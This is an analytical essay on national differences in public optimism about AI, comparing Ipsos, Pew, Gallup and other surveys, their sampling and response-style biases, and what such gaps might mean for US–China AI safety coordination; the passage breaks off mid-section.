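# Do National Differences in AI Optimism Shape the Prospects for International Safety Coordination?

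## What would have to be true for AI optimism to affect safety coordination?

Public opinion about artificial intelligence (AI) differs widely between countries. In a 2026 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 85% of respondents in China said that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 38% in the United States. People in India and much of Southeast Asia tend to answer more like people in China, and people in Canada and much of Europe more like Americans. Journalists and researchers usually call this a difference in AI optimism, a phrase that can mean either believing that AI will bring more benefit than harm or simply feeling good about it.

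China and the United States are also the two leading AI powers. Any ambitious safety coordination, meaning action by two or more states to reduce the dangers from AI, would need both of them. So people cite polling on AI optimism in the two countries when they argue about an AI race or a treaty.

### From a poll to a race or a treaty

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, drew the best-known conclusion at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026) reports that he cited an earlier pair of figures, 83% for China and 39% for the United States, and worried that 1,200 state laws "clamping down on innovation" could make America lose the race. The implied mechanism is that frightened voters want laws, the laws slow companies down, and a rival with contented voters pulls ahead.

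Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, start from a similar gap but give nearly the opposite advice. They see the contest as one over deployment, or getting AI into factories, ports and hospitals, and argue that people who distrust a technology will resist using it. To give Western publics grounds for trust, they want more independent testing and stronger protections for workers. The gap alone evidently does not determine what a government should do about it.

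Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes a pessimistic argument about treaties that is common among people who work on AI safety: America must slow down before someone builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a critique of one treaty proposal, likewise treats a deal with China as necessary for any global regime to succeed. Survey figures are weak support for the claim that China won't slow down, because the people who answer polls in China are mostly ordinary users of AI products, while the decision would fall to the Communist Party's leadership and, to a lesser extent, a few companies.

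### What "optimism" can mean

People can think AI does more good than harm and still be nervous about it. *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, reports that the worldwide share of respondents who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. The share whom these products made nervous also rose, to 52%. In India, nervousness rose by 14 percentage points in a year and excitement by 2. People who hold both views may be natural supporters of safety rules, but a survey that asks only whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks would count them as optimists and miss their nervousness.

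Benefit to oneself is also different from benefit to society. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) adopts a distinction from earlier research between being willing to use AI, being willing to let it make decisions, and judging it desirable for society. Zilan Qian gives historical background for this distinction in *China's Last Bus*, published in Asterisk. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million Chinese workers had lost their state-sector jobs, and the official account, then and since, has treated the layoffs as painful and necessary. Many people concluded that each new wave of change is the last bus, and that anyone who doesn't get on will be left behind. A respondent who thinks this way can truthfully say that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, meaning that it is good for the nation, or unavoidable, while expecting to suffer from it personally. Qian cites Chinese survey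 results in which 95% of respondents were willing to accept AI and 49% believed it would replace jobs.

Survey respondents and advocates of international agreements may also have different kinds of AI in mind. The Ipsos item concerns products and services, which most respondents probably take to mean chatbots, apps and perhaps driverless taxis. The more ambitious proposals for international agreement concern superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans at almost everything. Someone can be pleased with a medical chatbot and still want governments to forbid superintelligence. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued for caution about superintelligence in a state-run newspaper interview headlined "Better slow than sorry" (China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026)). His position doesn't require hostility to the AI already on sale.

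Much AI optimism may come from a general optimism about science and technology. Flanders and Nungsari analysed provisional World Values Survey answers from 40,960 people in 24 country samples on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. General optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor of a favourable answer in the pooled data and among the leading predictors in every national sample. This is a correlation, but it suggests that many respondents judged AI by their existing attitude to technology without weighing the specific dangers of AI.

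### Three levels of coordination

"Coordination" covers an equally wide range, and public opinion probably matters more at one end of it than at the other.

At the least demanding level of coordination, governments tell each other about accidents, test results or plans, and nobody has to give anything up. At their summit in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to cooperate on AI "guardrails". Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, counts this among the summit's few concrete results but adds that it remained unclear how the two countries would work together, so in practice it was an agreement to talk. Some international AI bodies deal with safety only incidentally. The World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, began with 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes it as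 an initiative for infrastructure and capacity in the Global South.

Common standards are a more demanding form of coordination. In 2023 the G7 governments endorsed a voluntary code of conduct under which developers of advanced AI should look for and reduce risks, including before release. Countries' rules can also become more alike without negotiation, because governments copy one another or because companies prefer to follow a single set of rules. This process is called regulatory convergence.

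At the most demanding level, states accept binding limits, such as a cap on the computing power anyone may use to train a model, and checks on whether they comply. No such agreement for advanced AI is in force. *A Narrow Path*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a treaty that would cover the technical routes to a misaligned superintelligence (one with aims its makers did not intend).

If optimism affects safety coordination at all, it is most likely to affect agreements that a leader would have to defend at home, such as a cap on AI training. A cap would hurt companies, investors and perhaps national pride. By contrast, a government can send scientists to compare test results without most voters noticing.

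### Five links between a survey and an agreement

The inference from poll to treaty needs all of the following.

1. The measured attitude gap, the difference between two countries' answers to the same survey question, reflects a real difference in what people think.
2. The difference concerns the dangers that an agreement would address.
3. It influences governments.
4. It changes their incentives to race or to regulate.
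5. The change is big enough to matter beside power, money and distrust.

Each of these five links sounds plausible, which makes it easy to overestimate the chance that all of them hold. If each had a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all five hold would be about 17%. The 70% is invented and the links are surely not independent, but relying on several plausible steps does make the conclusion less likely.

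Differences between countries in surveys may not reflect real differences in AI optimism. The samples may differ, for instance if a survey reaches mainly city dwellers in one country and everybody in another. Response style may also differ, meaning that people in one country are more inclined to agree or choose extreme answers, whatever the question. Fear or social pressure may also lead people to state views they do not hold, which is called preference falsification. Wang warns against taking Chinese acceptance of AI at face value for roughly this reason. According to The Star's *Where are China's AI doomers?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, posts about crashes involving self-driving cars drew wide attention in China before censors removed them.

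Censorship and falsification affect the gap differently, though. If people hide their worries from interviewers, the gap looks larger than it is. But if censorship kept them from hearing about the crashes, their optimism may be sincere, and then the gap is real. Inaccurate figures can still matter, because a politician who believes them can act on them, as the speech in Davos illustrates.

**Is it about the right dangers?** People who are optimistic about AI can still want it regulated. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed seven countries in December 2025 and found the highest support for regulating AI in China, the United Kingdom and the United States, a group that includes both ends of the Ipsos contrast. But support for regulation does not necessarily mean support for international regulation. In the same study, Chinese respondents preferred national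 to international regulation, and Americans showed no clear preference. American pessimism may partly reflect distrust of the US government. Stanford HAI reports that 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest figure of any country surveyed.

Governments can also use the same term for different dangers. Wang argues that, for Beijing, ideological control and regime security are at the core of "AI safety". Two delegations might therefore both be worried about AI safety but have different dangers in mind.

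**Do governments follow?** In early 2026, neither government's approach to AI seemed to reflect public opinion. Americans were among the world's more pessimistic people about AI, yet their administration was loosening the rules. Bove describes an action plan that dismantled many regulations and an executive order that weakened the states' safeguards. The Chinese public was hopeful, yet Xi Jinping told Communist Party leaders that AI must not "spiral out of control". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, collects starker warnings from Chinese scientists, including Zeng Yi's statement to the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. Experts with access to officials may influence policy more than millions of satisfied AI users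 do.

The influence may also run the other way, with policy producing some of the optimism. The Chinese state promotes AI as a source of growth and better lives, and The Star quotes many reasons why people believe it. Some parents let their children use AI toys because they assume the government would not permit harmful ones. In that case, it makes little sense to treat optimism as the cause.

AI optimism could affect safety coordination if it changes governments' incentives. Under race dynamics, rivals feel pressure to develop AI faster and with less care because each fears that the other will get ahead. Strategists often compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would be better off if both held back, yet each does better by pressing on, whatever the other does. Voters who worry about AI may punish a government for recklessness, which makes pressing on less attractive,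 while optimistic voters impose no such penalty.

But worry about AI can also make a country want to win rather than coordinate, because people who think AI is dangerous may conclude that it would be far more dangerous in a rival's hands. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Respondents who saw more benefit in AI were more supportive of these uses, as the researchers had predicted. Respondents who saw more risk were also more supportive, which the researchers had not predicted. They suggest that some people may see military AI as a strategic necessity. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that the American public cares strongly about keeping an edge over China.

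**Is the effect large enough?** AI optimism could affect safety coordination in the expected direction, but too little to notice. Wang lists deep mistrust and the fear that slowing down means losing among the obstacles to cooperation between Washington and Beijing, and both would remain even if the two publics agreed about everything. Technology companies also try to influence policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how they have used the threat of China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings to argue for lighter regulation, among other things. A policy analyst quoted there describes an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

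A country's relative strength in AI may matter more than its public's optimism. China is well behind the United States in computing power and data centres, as Thompson notes. A government that is behind could welcome a limit that holds the leader back, and the leader could refuse it, whatever their citizens think of AI.

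## How large are the reported gaps between countries?

The 47-point gap between China and the United States comes from one question in one survey. On other questions and in other surveys, the gap between hopeful and worried countries ranges from a few points to nearly 50, depending on what pollsters ask and which answers they allow.

### The Ipsos figures

Ipsos (2026) surveyed 23,532 people in 32 countries, including mainland China, in March and April 2026, mostly online. It asked whether they agreed with statements about products and services that use AI, including that these products have more benefits than drawbacks, that they make the respondent excited, and that they make the respondent nervous. Respondents judged each statement separately, so the same person could agree with all three.

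The table gives average agreement with the two statements about feelings. The British figures come from Ipsos' *The British reserve*, a commentary on the same survey.

| | Excited | Nervous |
|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 64% | 52% |
| Latin America | 56% | 47% |
| Europe | 39% | 50% |
| North America | 29% | 65% |
| Great Britain | 29% | 62% |
| All 32 countries | 51% | 50% |

Asia-Pacific and North America are 35 points apart on excitement but only 13 points apart on nervousness. The two Asia-Pacific figures add up to 116%, so on average at least 16% of respondents there said that AI products make them both excited and nervous. The North American figures add up to 94%, so it may be that no respondents there said both.

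Europeans were far less excited about AI than people in Asia-Pacific, but they were also two points less nervous, so the results don't fit a simple contrast between a confident East and a frightened West. The apparent European pessimism in these data is largely a lack of enthusiasm. The rich countries that are very nervous are the English-speaking ones. Ipsos places Britain in an anxious group with the United States, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand.

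The gap between the United States and China has hardly changed. Each country's 2026 figure for "more benefits than drawbacks" is within two points of the earlier one David Sacks cited in Davos, a difference that could be due to chance. Opinion in Britain has changed more. The share of Britons who see more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026, which is also the US figure. British excitement fell by 8 points in the last year.

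The share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI fell not just in Britain but in 17 of the 28 countries that Ipsos surveyed in both 2025 and 2026. Stanford HAI reported that the worldwide share had risen the year before. Ipsos suggests that disappointment with AI may explain part of the British decline. In Britain, 35% of people think AI has profoundly changed their daily lives in the past three to five years, compared with 54% across all the countries surveyed. People who find AI overhyped and people who fear it may both reject the claim that it has more benefits than drawbacks, but only those who fear it are obvious supporters of safety rules.

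Two other large surveys that included mainland China point the same way, although both asked about trust. In the 2025 Edelman Trust Barometer, an annual survey by a public relations firm, 72% of Chinese respondents and 32% of Americans said they trusted AI. A 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries. It found that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. This 18-point gap is much smaller than Edelman's 40-point gap, partly because it compares averages across many countries rather than two countries with very different levels of trust.

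### What happens when people have to choose

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, instead asks people whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. People with mixed feelings have to weigh them against each other or choose the middle option.

*Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports Pew's results from 25 countries, not including mainland China. In the median country, only 16% of adults were mainly excited about AI, while 34% were mainly concerned and 42% were equally excited and concerned. "Equally excited and concerned" was the most common answer in 15 of the 25 countries, and "mainly excited" was the most common in none.

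Gallup, another American polling company, tested a question asking whether AI made people feel more hopeful or more worried about the future. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, describe trial interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in late 2025. Interviewees kept refusing to choose. An Indian participant called herself "70% hopeful and 30% worried", and a British participant was calm about their own prospects but worried about people early in their careers. Gallup replaced the question with a series of yes/no questions about whether AI made people feel happy, sad, worried and so on.

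With that format, positive feelings about AI outweighed negative ones in 34 of the first 37 countries for which Gallup released results, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) lists the exceptions as the United States, Egypt and Palestine.

Less than a week earlier, Pew had published its own 37-country survey. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that this was the case in 34 of the 37 countries, coincidentally the same count as Gallup's. Pew's headline alone would suggest that the world was pessimistic about AI, the opposite of the impression Gallup's gives.

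The two results are compatible because Gallup asked about feelings and Pew asked for a forecast about employment. People can enjoy using a chatbot and still expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in their country. Gallup also found less optimism about AI's effect on people's countries than about its effect on their own lives. In 25 of its 37 countries, a majority of adults who knew of AI expected it to improve their daily lives, but a majority expected it to be good for their country in only 18.

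Gallup put its attitude questions only to people who had heard of AI, which may also have made its results somewhat more optimistic. In the median country, 81% of people knew of AI tools, so Gallup left out about a fifth of adults. Poushter and colleagues found that in many countries people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be mainly excited. The effect probably differs by topic, though. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) reports that in Pew's 2026 survey, people who knew more about AI were more worried about jobs.

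Surveys find American pessimism about AI regardless of question format. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five high-quality surveys with different wordings and found more negative than positive views in every one. The wording mainly changed the size of the groups. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 9% of Americans were mainly excited, 52% were mainly concerned and 37% were equally both. The mainly excited share was already only 11% in August 2024.

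### South Korea, enthusiastic or not

A country's reported optimism can depend heavily on the question asked, as South Korea's results show. In the Ipsos survey, 74% of South Koreans said that AI products made them excited, which would place the country among the more enthusiastic in the world. In Pew's 2025 survey, about 22% were mainly excited. The table compares South Korea with the United States, or with North America where Ipsos gives a regional average.

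| Survey and answer | South Korea | United States | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos 2026, excited | 74% | 29% (North America) | 45 |
| Pew 2025, mainly excited | 22% | 10% | 12 |
| Pew 2025, mainly concerned | 16% | 50% | 34 |
| Pew 2025, mainly excited minus mainly concerned | +6 | −40 | 46 |
| Pew 2026, expects fewer jobs | 76% | 71% | 5 |

Most of the fall from 74% to 22% probably comes from people with mixed feelings. Someone who is both excited and nervous counts as excited in the Ipsos survey but is likely to choose "equally concerned and excited" in Pew's. In a country with many such people, Pew's format removes most of the excited group. The share can't fall by as many points in a country where few people are excited under either format, so the gap between the two countries shrinks.

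The countries still differ when respondents face a forced choice. South Koreans were about twice as likely as Americans to be mainly excited, a gap of 12 points and a ratio close to the one in the Ipsos figures. The gap in concern was larger, at 34 points, with half of Americans mainly concerned compared with about one in six South Koreans. Subtracting the concerned share from the excited share in each country gives a 46-point gap, although that measure runs from −100 to +100, twice the range of an ordinary percentage. A writer could honestly report any of these three gaps from the same Pew question.

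The Ipsos and Pew figures differ in more than format. The surveys were about a year apart, the companies recruit people differently, and "products and services using AI" sounds more positive than "increased use", which leads people to think about where the trend will end. Excitement also varies with familiarity. Among South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI, Poushter and colleagues found 39% mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little.

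The last row of the table fits least well with a description of South Korea as optimistic. TechSpot reports that South Korea and Australia tied for the highest share of people expecting AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years, with the United States third. South Koreans are therefore slightly more pessimistic than Americans about jobs, though far more positive about AI in general. A researcher who used one general question to predict South Korean support for a particular policy could easily mistake opposition for support, or the reverse.

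### Differences within countries

National averages also hide a lot of disagreement within countries. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed answers from 29 countries in the 2024 round of the International Social Survey Programme. The questions concerned specific uses of AI: taking over human jobs, driving a car with the respondent in it, and performing a medical operation by robot. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 to 7% of the variation in answers, and the rest was between people living in the same country.

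A small share of the variation in answers can still go with large gaps between countries. For a yes/no question, the share due to countries is roughly the variance of the national percentages divided by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the proportion of all respondents who say yes. If opinion overall splits evenly, a share of 5 to 7% means that a country typically lies 11 to 13 points above or below the average, so two countries on opposite sides could easily be 25 points apart. Even the 47-point gap between China and the United States in the Ipsos survey would account for just under a quarter of the variation in a sample with equal numbers from each country.

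Some gaps within countries are as large as the widely reported gaps between them. In Pew's 2025 survey, 59% of Greek adults aged 50 and over were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 18% of those under 35. That 41-point gap is larger than the gap between the United States and South Korea on the same answer. In the United Kingdom, 47% of women and 32% of men were mainly concerned. Whether a country is mostly worried or mostly hopeful, its government therefore has many citizens with the opposite view to appeal to.

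### Which countries stay high or low

Some countries rank in roughly the same place whatever the question. The United States is near the pessimistic end in the Ipsos, Pew and Gallup surveys, and Canada usually ranks close to it. Pew Research Center (2025) found only 9% of Canadians mainly excited about AI, the lowest share in 25 countries. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told Gault that Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland, the Netherlands and Malta all ranked near the top for worry. Ipsos, using different questions, also identified the first four as part of a group of anxious English-speaking countries, so it is unlikely that one pollster's wording created the pattern.

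Diego-Rosell said that worrying about AI "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon". That seems too strong, since he had not yet seen results from Germany or France, and Egypt and Palestine were two of the three countries where negative feelings prevailed. He suggested that people who are already stressed and worried may carry those feelings over to AI, and he acknowledged that Gallup's data cannot separate feelings about AI from general stress and worry. The same doubt applies to the United States, where some of what pollsters record as an opinion of AI may be a general bad mood.

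China scores high in every survey here that published a Chinese figure, whether the question was about benefits or trust. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the Chinese respondents to the Ipsos, Edelman and KPMG surveys all answered online, and Pew's 2025 survey did not cover China and so can't be used to check their answers. Pew's question would be particularly useful to ask in China, because if feelings there are as mixed as in South Korea, many of the 85% who see more benefits than drawbacks would choose the middle answer.

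Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* notes that the other hopeful countries differ in income, geography and politics. It lists South Korea, India, Israel and Nigeria as the least sceptical in Pew's 2025 data. Israel had the largest share of people who were mainly excited, at 29%. TechSpot reports that in 2026 it was the only one of Pew's 37 countries where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned, though press accounts differ.

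Income explains some of the pattern. People in richer countries tend to be more pessimistic in Pew's surveys, and GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a similar, growing gap in a 2026 poll by the research company Public First. Israel and South Korea are exceptions, since both are rich. In poorer countries, low pessimism often goes with uncertainty rather than an expectation of more jobs. Across Pew's 37 countries, a median of 46% expected fewer jobs, 9% expected more, and 25% weren't sure. In Thailand and the Philippines, "not sure" was more common than "fewer jobs". "More jobs" came out ahead only in Nigeria, by 27% to 26%.

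Asian countries differ too much in their attitudes to AI to be treated as one group. Stanford HAI describes Southeast Asians as consistently the most optimistic about AI, but Bautista and colleagues found more concern in the Philippines than in any of the other 28 countries they studied, for all three uses of AI they examined. People in Japan and South Korea were comparatively comfortable with driverless cars and robotic surgery. The two findings about Southeast Asia may both be right, since people can expect AI to do good overall and still not want robotic surgery.

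Western countries also differ from one another. In Pew's 2025 survey, about half of Italians and Greeks were mainly concerned about AI, as in the United States, while 22% of Swedes were mainly excited, the same share as in South Korea. Most accounts of the gap place Brazil in neither camp. Brazilians were as worried as Americans in Pew's survey, although Ipsos found Latin Americans more excited than nervous.

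## Are the samples and the answers comparable?

The Ipsos survey probably exaggerates the contrast between China and the United States, both because different kinds of people take part in each country and because they use the answer options differently. Neither difference seems large enough to produce the contrast.

### Who takes part

Ipsos says its samples in mainland China, India, Indonesia and a dozen other countries are more urban, educated or affluent than the general population. The Indian sample is an extreme case. In a separate India report, Ipsos (2026) says all 1,000 respondents came from NCCS A, the top band of a scale Indian market researchers use to rank households by education and possessions. In Ipsos' *71% Indians Say AI's Societal Benefits Outweigh Environmental Costs* (2026), the head of Ipsos India describes the respondents' views as those of a higher socio-economic class,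 with an urban slant.

These respondents know far more about AI than most Indians do. In the Ipsos survey, 82% said they understood what AI is. A year earlier, Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that fewer than half of Indian adults had heard even a little about it. Only 14% had heard a lot, according to BOOM's *India Ranks Lowest in Global Awareness of AI, Pew Survey Finds*. Ipsos's finding that 80% of Indians see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products therefore describes affluent people with internet access. Many other Indians may have no view of AI.

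The size of the distortion depends on two unknowns: how many adults resemble the sample, and what the others think. If *c* is the share of adults who resemble the sample, *s* is the sample's figure and *r* is the figure among everybody else, then:

national figure = *c* × *s* + (1 − *c*) × *r*

Suppose that 60% of Chinese adults resemble the Ipsos respondents, 85% of whom saw more benefits than drawbacks, and that only 50% of other Chinese adults would agree. The national figure would then be 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 50 = 71%. The 60% and the 50% are invented, but even if none of the other adults agreed, the national figure would be 51%, a slim majority and still above the US figure of 38%.

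The same formula gives almost no information about India. If a quarter of Indian adults resemble the Ipsos sample, the national figure could be anywhere from 20% to 95%.

The people whom online surveys miss are probably less favourable to AI. In the World Values Survey data that Flanders and Nungsari analysed, university education and email use were both associated with a favourable view. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people in emerging economies were more positive than people in advanced ones even after researchers controlled for age and education. That control only partly addresses the problem, because it compares graduates with graduates among people who take online surveys and can't account for people the survey never reached.

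The World Risk Poll, which Gallup conducted for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, provides better evidence because it did not rely on online panels. In 2019 it asked about 154,000 people in 142 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. In an Oxford analysis of the answers, 9% of people in China expected mostly harm, compared with 47% in North America (Oxford Internet Institute, *Global public opinion split on benefits of AI finds new Oxford study*). The gap between China and North America therefore predates ChatGPT and appears in a survey with much better coverage than Ipsos's.

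The World Risk Poll also suggests that online surveys overstate optimism in some poorer regions. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms* reports that in 2021, 51% of people in Eastern Africa expected AI to mostly harm people in their country. In Eastern Asia, 57% expected it to mostly help and 13% to mostly harm. The other 30% gave neither answer, so a low figure for harm doesn't mean everyone else was optimistic.

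The World Values Survey shows smaller differences between groups of countries than Ipsos does. Flanders and Nungsari sorted its 24 samples into three groups by similarity of values. Among people who called AI either good or bad for humanity, the share who chose "good" ranged only from 57% to 66% across the groups. It was 61% in the group that includes the United States, Canada, Japan, Singapore and Thailand, and highest in the group of Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco. In the Ipsos survey, Asia-Pacific and North America were 35 points apart on excitement.

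This comparison is rough. Group averages hide differences between individual countries, and the data included neither China nor India. The percentages also leave out respondents who had never heard of AI, about 12% of the total, and those who answered "don't know". Including both groups lowers the favourable share across all 24 samples from 57% to 47%.

Random samples can also be unrepresentative, because many of the people invited don't take part. Pew Research Center recruits its American panel by writing to randomly chosen addresses. Of the panel members it selected for its June 2025 survey, 88% responded, but the response rate was 3% after counting everyone who had declined to join the panel or had dropped out of it. Pew adjusts the results for education, party and other characteristics, but people willing to join a panel could still differ from other people in how they feel about technology.

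### Answering habits

Researchers distinguish three main response styles. Acquiescence is a habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content. Extreme responding is a preference for the ends of a scale, and midpoint responding is a preference for the middle.

Acquiescence is the obvious worry with the Ipsos statements. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of family values in Europe, cites evidence that it is more common among older and less educated people, and more common in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England. A review of research on health surveys, *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities*, describes growing evidence that links all three response styles to collectivist cultures, including those in Asia, Africa and Latin America. People in some of these regions agree most with favourable statements about AI.

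The evidence on China in particular is weaker. *Vicarious experiences of touch (mirror touch) in a Chinese sample* compared Chinese scores on several psychological questionnaires with published Western scores. The Chinese participants scored 0.58 standard deviations lower on a depression scale and 0.23 higher on a reactive aggression scale. These results don't fit the idea that Chinese respondents have a general habit of agreeing, which should have raised their scores on all the questionnaires. However, the samples had a few hundred people at most, and people may deny depression for other reasons.

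Coverage and acquiescence may also partly offset each other. If less educated and older people acquiesce most, a sample of educated city dwellers will acquiesce less than the whole population would. The Ipsos sample may therefore overstate Chinese optimism because of who is in it, but with less acquiescence than a full national sample would have.

A tendency to choose the ends or the middle of a scale can distort comparisons even when no one agrees too readily. *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons* (Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser, 2024) illustrates this with a nine-point scale. Two countries can have the same average feeling, yet people in one typically answer 6 and people in the other 8, because the second group uses the middle of the scale for a narrower range of feelings. The paper also reanalyses a 45-country study which had found that the self-reported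 intensity of love rose with economic development up to a point and then fell. Once the analysis allowed for extreme responding, the coefficient for this curve shrank from −0.29 to −0.14 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

Extreme responding affects the headline figures on AI less than it affects an average on a nine-point scale. When a pollster combines everyone who agrees, strongly or somewhat, a preference for the stronger answer does not change the total. Midpoint responding matters more because it lowers the totals on both sides. Pew's "equally concerned and excited" is an attractive midpoint, and some people who choose it may be avoiding a commitment.

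Research Live's *Lost in translation?* reports that Japanese respondents choose the ends of scales unusually rarely and the middle unusually often, and that Chinese respondents differ significantly from them. Some of the difference between Japan and China in AI surveys could therefore come from how people answer scales. Nor can researchers correct the results for a single "Asian" way of answering.

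Vague opinions aren't the only source of these habits. He and van de Vijver (2016), in *Response styles in factual items*, examined the answers of 152,514 people in 22 countries to an international survey of adult skills. They found response styles even in answers to factual questions, and the differences between countries resembled those earlier research had found for attitudes.

### Four remedies

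One remedy for acquiescence is to include as many unfavourable statements about AI as favourable ones, so that a person who agrees with all of them scores in the middle. The General Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence Scale includes both kinds. But when Yamaguchi, Hashimoto and Saito (2025), in *GAAIS-J*, tested a Japanese version on 3,689 people, positive and negative attitudes formed two separate dimensions. Someone who agrees with both kinds of statement may have mixed feelings, and average scores don't distinguish that person from someone who agrees out of habit.

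Forced-choice questions avoid this by making people pick a side. The World Risk Poll made respondents say whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm. Neither answer was the agreeable one, so acquiescence can't easily explain why so few people in China expected harm. A habit of picking the first option could still affect the results. Pew checks its American data for people who always choose the first or last answer, or who skip many questions, and it removed only three respondents from each of two surveys in 2025.

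A more ambitious method uses anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people whom respondents rate on the same scale they use for themselves. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexican respondents, although Mexican voters had recently removed their long-ruling party from power and Chinese citizens had no comparable opportunity.

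The same respondents also rated five imaginary people who lacked clean drinking water. One supported an opposition candidate who seemed likely to win. Another, Moses, couldn't vote, thought nobody in government cared, and "suffers in silence". Among the Chinese respondents, 40% gave themselves less say than they gave Moses. When King and colleagues compared each respondent's self-rating with that respondent's ratings of the imaginary people, the ranking of the two countries reversed.

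In its simplest form, the correction is:

corrected position = (*y* − *z*₁) / (*z*₂ − *z*₁)

Here *y* is the respondent's self-rating, and *z*₁ and *z*₂ are her ratings of a low and a high vignette. In a survey on AI optimism, the low vignette could describe a person who expects AI to take her job, and the high vignette a person who expects it to cure her illness. A respondent who rates herself 4, the first person 2 and the second 5 has a corrected position of about 0.67. Another whose ratings, in the same order, are 3, 1 and 3 has a position of 1, and is more optimistic despite the lower self-rating.

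The method requires people to rate themselves and the imaginary people by the same standard, and everyone to understand the descriptions in the same way. The second requirement is doubtful for AI, since losing a job is worse in some countries than in others. The Mexican case also doesn't imply that China and the United States would swap positions on AI optimism, because "a lot of say" has no fixed meaning, whereas "more benefits than drawbacks" at least has a natural dividing line.

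The fourth remedy, a test of measurement invariance, checks whether a set of questions works in the same way in different groups. The usual model treats each answer as an intercept, plus a loading multiplied by the person's attitude, plus noise. The loading is how strongly the answer depends on the attitude, and the intercept is how high people answer when the attitude is at its zero point. Researchers test in three steps:

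1. Configural invariance: the same questions belong together in every group.
2. Metric invariance: the loadings are equal.
3. Scalar invariance: the intercepts are equal too.

Comparing national averages requires the third step because people in one country may agree more readily with every statement. Their intercepts are then higher, which raises their average even if their attitudes are the same as elsewhere.

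AI attitude scales have passed such tests mostly within single countries. In *Adaptation and Psychometric Properties of an Attitude toward Artificial Intelligence Scale (AIAS-4)*, the scale worked almost identically for male and female nurses in Peru. Li, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, tested a Chinese scale on 920 undergraduates, comparing genders and academic disciplines. Neither result shows that a Chinese score means the same as an American one. The tests also need several questions about one attitude, so researchers can't apply them to the single Ipsos statement about benefits and drawbacks.

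Research on political attitudes gives little reason to assume that the answers would pass a test of scalar invariance. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026), which combines surveys from 155 countries, notes that researchers have repeatedly rejected full scalar invariance for concepts like the ones it measures. It also finds that two survey programmes can place the same country's population as much as 1.04 standard deviations apart, whereas successive rounds of one programme that repeats its questions differ on average by only 0.02 to 0.13. If attitudes are normally distributed, a difference of 1.04 would put the average person in one survey at about the 85th percentile of the other. A poll with steady results from year to year may therefore still be off by a large amount each time.

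Corrections can also remove real information. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2017), an article on the management researcher Anne-Wil Harzing's website, reports that people with more prior knowledge of a subject gave more extreme answers to some questions, probably because they were more confident. Removing all extreme responding would remove that information too. Ulitzsch and colleagues recommend trying several plausible corrections and checking whether the conclusion holds, since it isn't clear which is best.

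### How much of China's optimism could be acquiescence?

Answers to two other statements in the 2026 Ipsos survey give some reason to suspect acquiescence in China. There, 79% agreed with "I don't always trust AI tools, but I use them anyway" and 52% agreed with "I trust AI tools, so I don't check their work". These add up to 131%, so at least 31% must have agreed with both, assuming that the same people judged both statements.

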